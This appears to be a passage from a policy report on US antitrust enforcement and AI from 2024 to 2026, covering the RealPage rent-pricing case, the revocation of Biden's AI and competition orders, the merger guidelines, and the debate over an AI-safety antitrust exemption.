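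A month before the joint statement, the Division and the FTC had reportedly settled a long dispute over which of them would investigate which AI companies. ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles* attributed the news to an anonymous source and said that the stalemate had limited the government's ability to respond. GZERO Media reported that the Division took Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. If the account is right, the dispute continued for seven months after Biden called for action on key inputs. In September 2024 Nvidia denied a news report that the Division had sent it a subpoena, and the Division had brought no case against the company by the time Kanter left.

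Kanter's lawyers made their most concrete proposals about AI companies in the older Sherman Act lawsuit over Google's search monopoly. After winning the case in August 2024, they asked the judge that November to bar Google from holding stakes in AI products that compete with search. They also asked that publishers be allowed to keep their material out of Google's AI training, which would have addressed some of the concerns Kanter had raised at Stanford.

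### How pricing software can become collusion

The Division went furthest in cases about algorithms that recommend prices. These programs are much older and simpler than chatbots, but they raise the question of whether companies can collude through a machine. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that helps landlords set rents. The method that its accusers describe works roughly like this:

1. Competing landlords each give the software company private information, such as the rents that tenants have actually agreed to pay.
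2. The software uses the combined information to recommend a rent for each landlord's apartments.
3. The landlords tend to accept the recommendations, knowing that their competitors use the same product.
4. Each landlord then has less reason to offer a discount, because it expects its competitors to hold their rents up too.

Suppose a landlord has 100 apartments and rents out 95 of them at $2,000 a month, earning $190,000. If it alone raises the rent to $2,100, some tenants leave for cheaper buildings. With 85 apartments occupied, it earns only $178,500. If the other landlords raise their rents at the same time, tenants have fewer places to go, so the landlord might keep 93 apartments occupied and earn $195,300. The other landlords gain in the same way.

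Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so companies that independently arrive at the same price do not violate it. But competitors can agree through an intermediary without speaking to each other, if each takes part on the understanding that the others will too. The legal dispute is about when using the same program amounts to such an understanding.

Renters filed a series of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies in late 2022 and early 2023. Arnold & Porter noted that the Division supported them in a court filing on 15 November 2023, arguing that they had plausibly alleged a violation of section 1. The filing came just over two weeks after Biden signed the AI order, but the Division's investigation of RealPage had been publicly known since November 2022.

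On 28 March 2024 the Division and the FTC made a similar filing in a private case about rooms at casino hotels in Atlantic City. Kanter cited it in a note to his Stanford speech. The agencies argued that competitors can fix prices through an algorithm without communicating directly, even if each remains free to reject the algorithm's recommendations. The judge dismissed the case that September. The guests had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, which was the first step in the case against RealPage.

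The Division and eight states sued RealPage in federal court in North Carolina on 23 August 2024. They alleged that the company relied on landlords' private data, built features into its software to limit rent cuts, and hosted meetings where competing landlords shared sensitive information, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*. They also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for revenue management software. In January 2025, after Kanter had left, the Division added several large landlords as defendants.

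The Trump administration continued the case after revoking the AI order, which is good evidence that the case did not depend on the order. On 24 November 2025 the Division announced a settlement that bars RealPage from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents, as the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains. RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed to help the Division against the landlords. It denied wrongdoing, and its lawyer said the Division had blessed "the legality of RealPage’s prior and planned product changes", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The two sides settled without a trial, so the federal case produced no ruling on whether the software broke the law.

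The landlords have been settling too. The judge approved an agreement with Greystar on 2 March 2026 (Fowler 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*) and had approved one with LivCor by 1 July (Mealey's 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). Willow Bridge followed later that month. In the renters' separate lawsuits, a court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some of the states that sued alongside the Division are still pursuing RealPage. The company argues that its federal settlement leaves them nothing to sue over, and in September 2026 a group of them asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

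## The revocation of both orders and what outlasted them, 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and a month after Kanter left the Division. He revoked dozens of Biden's other directives at the same time, but the competition order stayed in force for almost seven more months.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order on AI. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures. Biden had given the Antitrust Division no specific task, so there was little to review there, and the effects were greater elsewhere. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2024 guidance on AI, although it kept the advice that agencies should avoid dependence on one supplier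 and be able to move their data and models. That August the Commerce Department took back billions of dollars meant for Natcast, the nonprofit running the semiconductor center.

Trump revoked the competition order on 13 August 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14337* (2025), whose operative part is a single sentence. He gave no reasons and, unlike in January, did not ask anyone to review what agencies had done under the old order. The Competition Council lost its mandate because it had no other legal basis. Biden's order had also encouraged agencies to consult the Attorney General or the FTC chair on major transactions, and the revocation ended that standing policy.

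### The argument over the competition order

Gail Slater, whom the Senate had confirmed as Kanter's successor in March 2025, gave some reasons the same day. In the Justice Department's *Statement on Revocation of Biden-Harris Executive Order on Competition* (2025), she said the administration's approach was about free markets, "not enabling regulators and bureaucrats to prescribe outcomes". The Antitrust Division called Biden's order "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and preferred "tailored executive orders" on particular problems, such as drug prices.

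The Division also listed two changes it had made to merger review. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. The Division had resumed ending the wait early for harmless deals. It had also resumed settling merger cases with consent decrees, court-approved agreements that often require a company to sell part of its business. It had made both changes while Biden's order was still in force, so the order can't have been much of an obstacle. The agencies had stopped shortening the wait in February 2021, five months before Biden signed the order, and the FTC under Khan had already announced that the practice would return.

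FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the order reflected "undue hostility toward mergers and acquisitions". Sandeep Vaheesan disputed that, and the Division's record on mergers under Kanter supports him. Ferguson's complaint is also hard to reconcile with his decision six months earlier to keep the 2023 merger guidelines. He could reasonably answer that he objected less to the guidelines than to how Khan and Kanter had used their discretion, including their reluctance to settle.

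The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) applauded the revocation. Its antitrust chief, Sean Heather, said Biden had tried to use "the power of big government to supplant our market-driven economy". Common Dreams reported that Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, sarcastically congratulated Trump on winning the Chamber's approval.

The consumer group Public Knowledge made the most detailed argument against the revocation in *A Setback for Digital Fairness* (2025). The group accepted that pending cases against large technology companies would continue, but worried that without a common policy from the White House, the Division and the FTC would prefer "back-door negotiated resolutions" to breaking companies up.

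The group's main evidence was the Division's settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which wanted to buy Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment. Career staff had objected to the terms, and the dispute ended in several dismissals. One of those dismissed, Slater's deputy Roger Alford, accused lobbyists of bringing a "pay-to-play approach" to enforcement. But the settlement came in June 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, so the order evidently gave no protection against the kind of pressure Alford described.

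### What the revocation could not undo

Trump left "the authority granted by law" to each department untouched, in almost the same words Biden had used in 2021. The Division's lawsuits rest on the Sherman and Clayton Acts, which only Congress can repeal, so they continue until a judge decides them or the Division settles or drops them. More than a year after Kanter left, his cases against Visa, Agri Stats and Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, were still pending.

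The Division and the FTC issued the 2023 merger guidelines in their own names, so the guidelines stand until the agencies choose to withdraw them. In February 2025 Ferguson told his staff that they would remain in effect, and Omeed Assefi, then the Division's acting head, sent a similar memo. According to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*, Ferguson argued that businesses need stability from one administration to the next and rejected calls to bring back the 2010 guidelines.

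The guidelines were still in place that October. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) cautioned that the new leadership might not use all the theories in them, and noted that no court had yet issued a written opinion in a merger case brought by the Trump administration. The agencies do not appear to have replaced the guidelines since. Keeping them has few drawbacks for the agencies, which can cite the parts they like and ignore the rest.

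In October 2024 the FTC, with the Division's agreement, issued a binding rule that greatly expanded the form companies file to notify the government of a merger. A federal court in Texas set the new form aside on 12 February 2026 as unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. The agencies have had to accept the old form while the FTC appeals, according to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The merger guidelines are harder to challenge this way because they do not require companies to do anything.

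The Division's other guidance has had mixed fortunes:

- **Bank mergers.** Two bank regulators that had tightened their own merger policies on the same day as the Division, in September 2024, reversed themselves in May 2025. The Division did not join them by restoring its 1995 guidelines.
- **Patents.** No new statement on standards patents followed the 2022 withdrawal under Kanter. In June 2025, however, the Division and the Patent and Trademark Office sided with patent owners in a Texas case against Samsung. They argued that even an owner that makes no products of its own may deserve a court order against an infringer.
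- **Workers.** Ferguson had voted against the January 2025 guidelines, largely because the outgoing administration was issuing them in its last days. He did not withdraw them when he took over the FTC, and he soon set up a task force on labor markets.
- **Collaboration between competitors.** Nine days before Kanter left, the Division and the FTC withdrew their guidelines of 2000 on this subject without replacing them. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, including algorithmic pricing and information sharing, Arnold & Porter noted.

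The prosecutions over workers' pay also continued after Kanter left. In April 2025 a jury in Las Vegas convicted a home-nursing executive of fixing nurses' wages, in a case Kanter's prosecutors had brought in 2023. It was the Division's first trial victory in a wage-fixing case.

The cooperation agreements did not depend on the competition order either, because the agencies had signed them under their own powers. But the agreements have little effect if officials stop using them, and the White House no longer has a council to ask whether officials still do. The farming partnership clearly still had support. In September 2025, six weeks after the revocation, the Division signed a new agreement with the Department of Agriculture on the high cost of seed, fertilizer and farm equipment.

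### Trump's own orders on competition

Trump had begun issuing narrower orders on competition before he revoked Biden's. In March 2025 he told the Attorney General and the FTC to make sure competition law was properly enforced in live entertainment, where the Division was already suing Live Nation. In April he gave agencies 70 days to list regulations that create monopolies or keep new companies out of a market. They had to consult the Attorney General and the FTC chair, who would help decide which rules to recommend for repeal. The April order treated regulations as the likely problem. Biden had mostly asked agencies to use their rules to promote competition, though he also wanted to remove some restrictions, such as those on selling hearing aids without a prescription.

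Trump's order of 6 December 2025 on food prices is closer to Biden's. Trump required the Attorney General and the FTC chair each to set up a task force to investigate price fixing and other anticompetitive conduct in the food supply, with particular attention to foreign-owned companies. He named meat processing, seeds, fertilizer and equipment as areas of concern. Kanter's Division had spent three years working on much the same industries.

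Trump was also more direct than Biden, who had "encouraged" the Attorney General to enforce the antitrust laws and had barred his Competition Council from discussing particular cases. A month before the food order, Trump announced on social media that he had asked the Justice Department to investigate the meatpackers. The Department could have opened that investigation without his request, but under the rules Garland set in 2021, such a request would have had to go privately through a few senior officials.

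### Competition in AI policy

Trump's January 2025 order on AI has no counterpart to section 5.3 of Biden's. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 favors better access to computing power for startups and academics, but it does not tell agencies to act against concentrated control of key inputs. It also calls for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".

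Even so, enforcers are still concerned about key inputs. Ferguson has said he worries that existing monopolies in chips, energy and construction could squeeze AI developers, or that a company could buy control of a chokepoint, according to Broadband Breakfast. Biden and Kanter had warned of much the same thing. In April 2026 Assefi, by then acting head of the Division for a second time, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the law by sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

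The question became more urgent in September 2026, when the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic asked for antitrust permission so that competing companies could agree to slow development for safety reasons. Without that permission, such an agreement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they produce. Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want an exemption while also lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). By October the administration was calling the idea "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

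Trump could not grant a full exemption by executive order. The Division can tell companies that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue unless Congress changed the law.

### The Division after Slater

Slater stepped down in February 2026, after less than a year in the job. Officials cited in B99.9's *Gail Slater, DOJ’s deputy antitrust chief, stepping down* said the department's leaders had lost confidence in her and gave her a choice between resigning and being fired. The week before she left, she had tried to send away her chief of staff, but Attorney General Pam Bondi overruled her, the Washington Examiner (2026) reported. Assefi took over on an interim basis.

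In June 2026 Todd Blanche, who had succeeded Bondi, put Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward in charge of the Division, and Assefi prepared to leave, according to the Miami Herald's *Stanley Woodward to run US DOJ's antitrust division, MLex reports*. Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, took over without a formal announcement and without the Senate considering him for the post, which Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* described as a source of concern. In September he defended the role of political appointees in antitrust, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials, as quoted in Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*.

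Woodward has a point about formal authority, since the Attorney General has always been able to overrule the head of the Division. Garland chose to leave most case decisions to the officials below him, but this was only a norm, so his successors could abandon it without any order being revoked.

### What Kanter has said since leaving office

Kanter joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in October 2025 (Marx, 2025, *Kanter joins faculty of Carnegie-Mellon University*). He also teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, where he studied law, and contributes to the business channel CNBC, according to WashU Law's *Jonathan Kanter*. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the revocation of either order.

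Kanter has often spoken about AI, mostly in connection with Google. In late April 2025, days after the Division won a second monopoly case against the company, over advertising technology, he gave an interview to Nilay Patel, *Former DOJ antitrust chief says a Google break up will benefit the internet*. He argued that antitrust matters most at "inflection points in the market", when a new technology threatens an established company and the company tries to extend its dominance to that technology. He expected Google to earn money from consumer AI through advertising, using the same infrastructure at issue in the two cases. He therefore wanted remedies that covered AI as well as search, and he wanted Google broken up.

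Patel objected that AI companies were not underdogs. Kanter replied that he was not trying to protect OpenAI, and that enforcers had to go "giant by giant" to stop each one from using power in one market to dominate another. He treated privacy, copyright and safety as separate problems. He thought competition should come first, with regulation for whatever it failed to solve. That order is open to question, because competition can also push companies to release products before they are safe.

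Kanter's successors and the courts gave him less than he wanted. In March 2025 the Division dropped his request that Google sell its stakes in AI companies and asked instead for advance notice of new investments. On 2 September the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, though he banned exclusive distribution deals, including for Google's AI app, Gemini. Kanter wrote that week in *Why Google Got Off Easy*, an essay for the *New York Times*, that the court had a "wide-open shot" and did not take it.

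In *Antitrust for the AI Era*, a set of slides dated 6 February 2026, Kanter (2026) looked to recent appeals court decisions for ways to police AI, highlighting three monopolization rulings from 2020, 2023 and 2024. A monopolist is usually free to choose whom it deals with, and since the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision of 2004, many defendants have argued that a monopolist never has to help a rival. In the 2020 ruling, *Viamedia*, the appeals court rejected that reading and held that a refusal to cooperate can sometimes break the law. That reasoning could matter for AI if a company that controls chips or cloud computing cuts off a competitor. It rests entirely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, so it is available whatever a President orders.

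Kanter came closest to discussing the competition order on 27 February 2026, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call with Jonathan Kanter on The Ticketmaster–Live Nation Lawsuit* (2026). The host, Teddy Downey, contrasted Biden's "all of government approach" with Trump's tariffs, which Downey thought were raising prices because nobody was policing the protected industries. Kanter agreed that current policy felt "incoherent" and blamed an administration divided between populists, libertarians and opportunists. He conceded that coordinating so large a government was hard even with good intentions, and that Democrats had disagreed among themselves about competition.

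On the same call, he recalled criticism that his Division had been "independent to a fault" from the White House, sometimes even on policy. He conceded that this criticism was perhaps fair.
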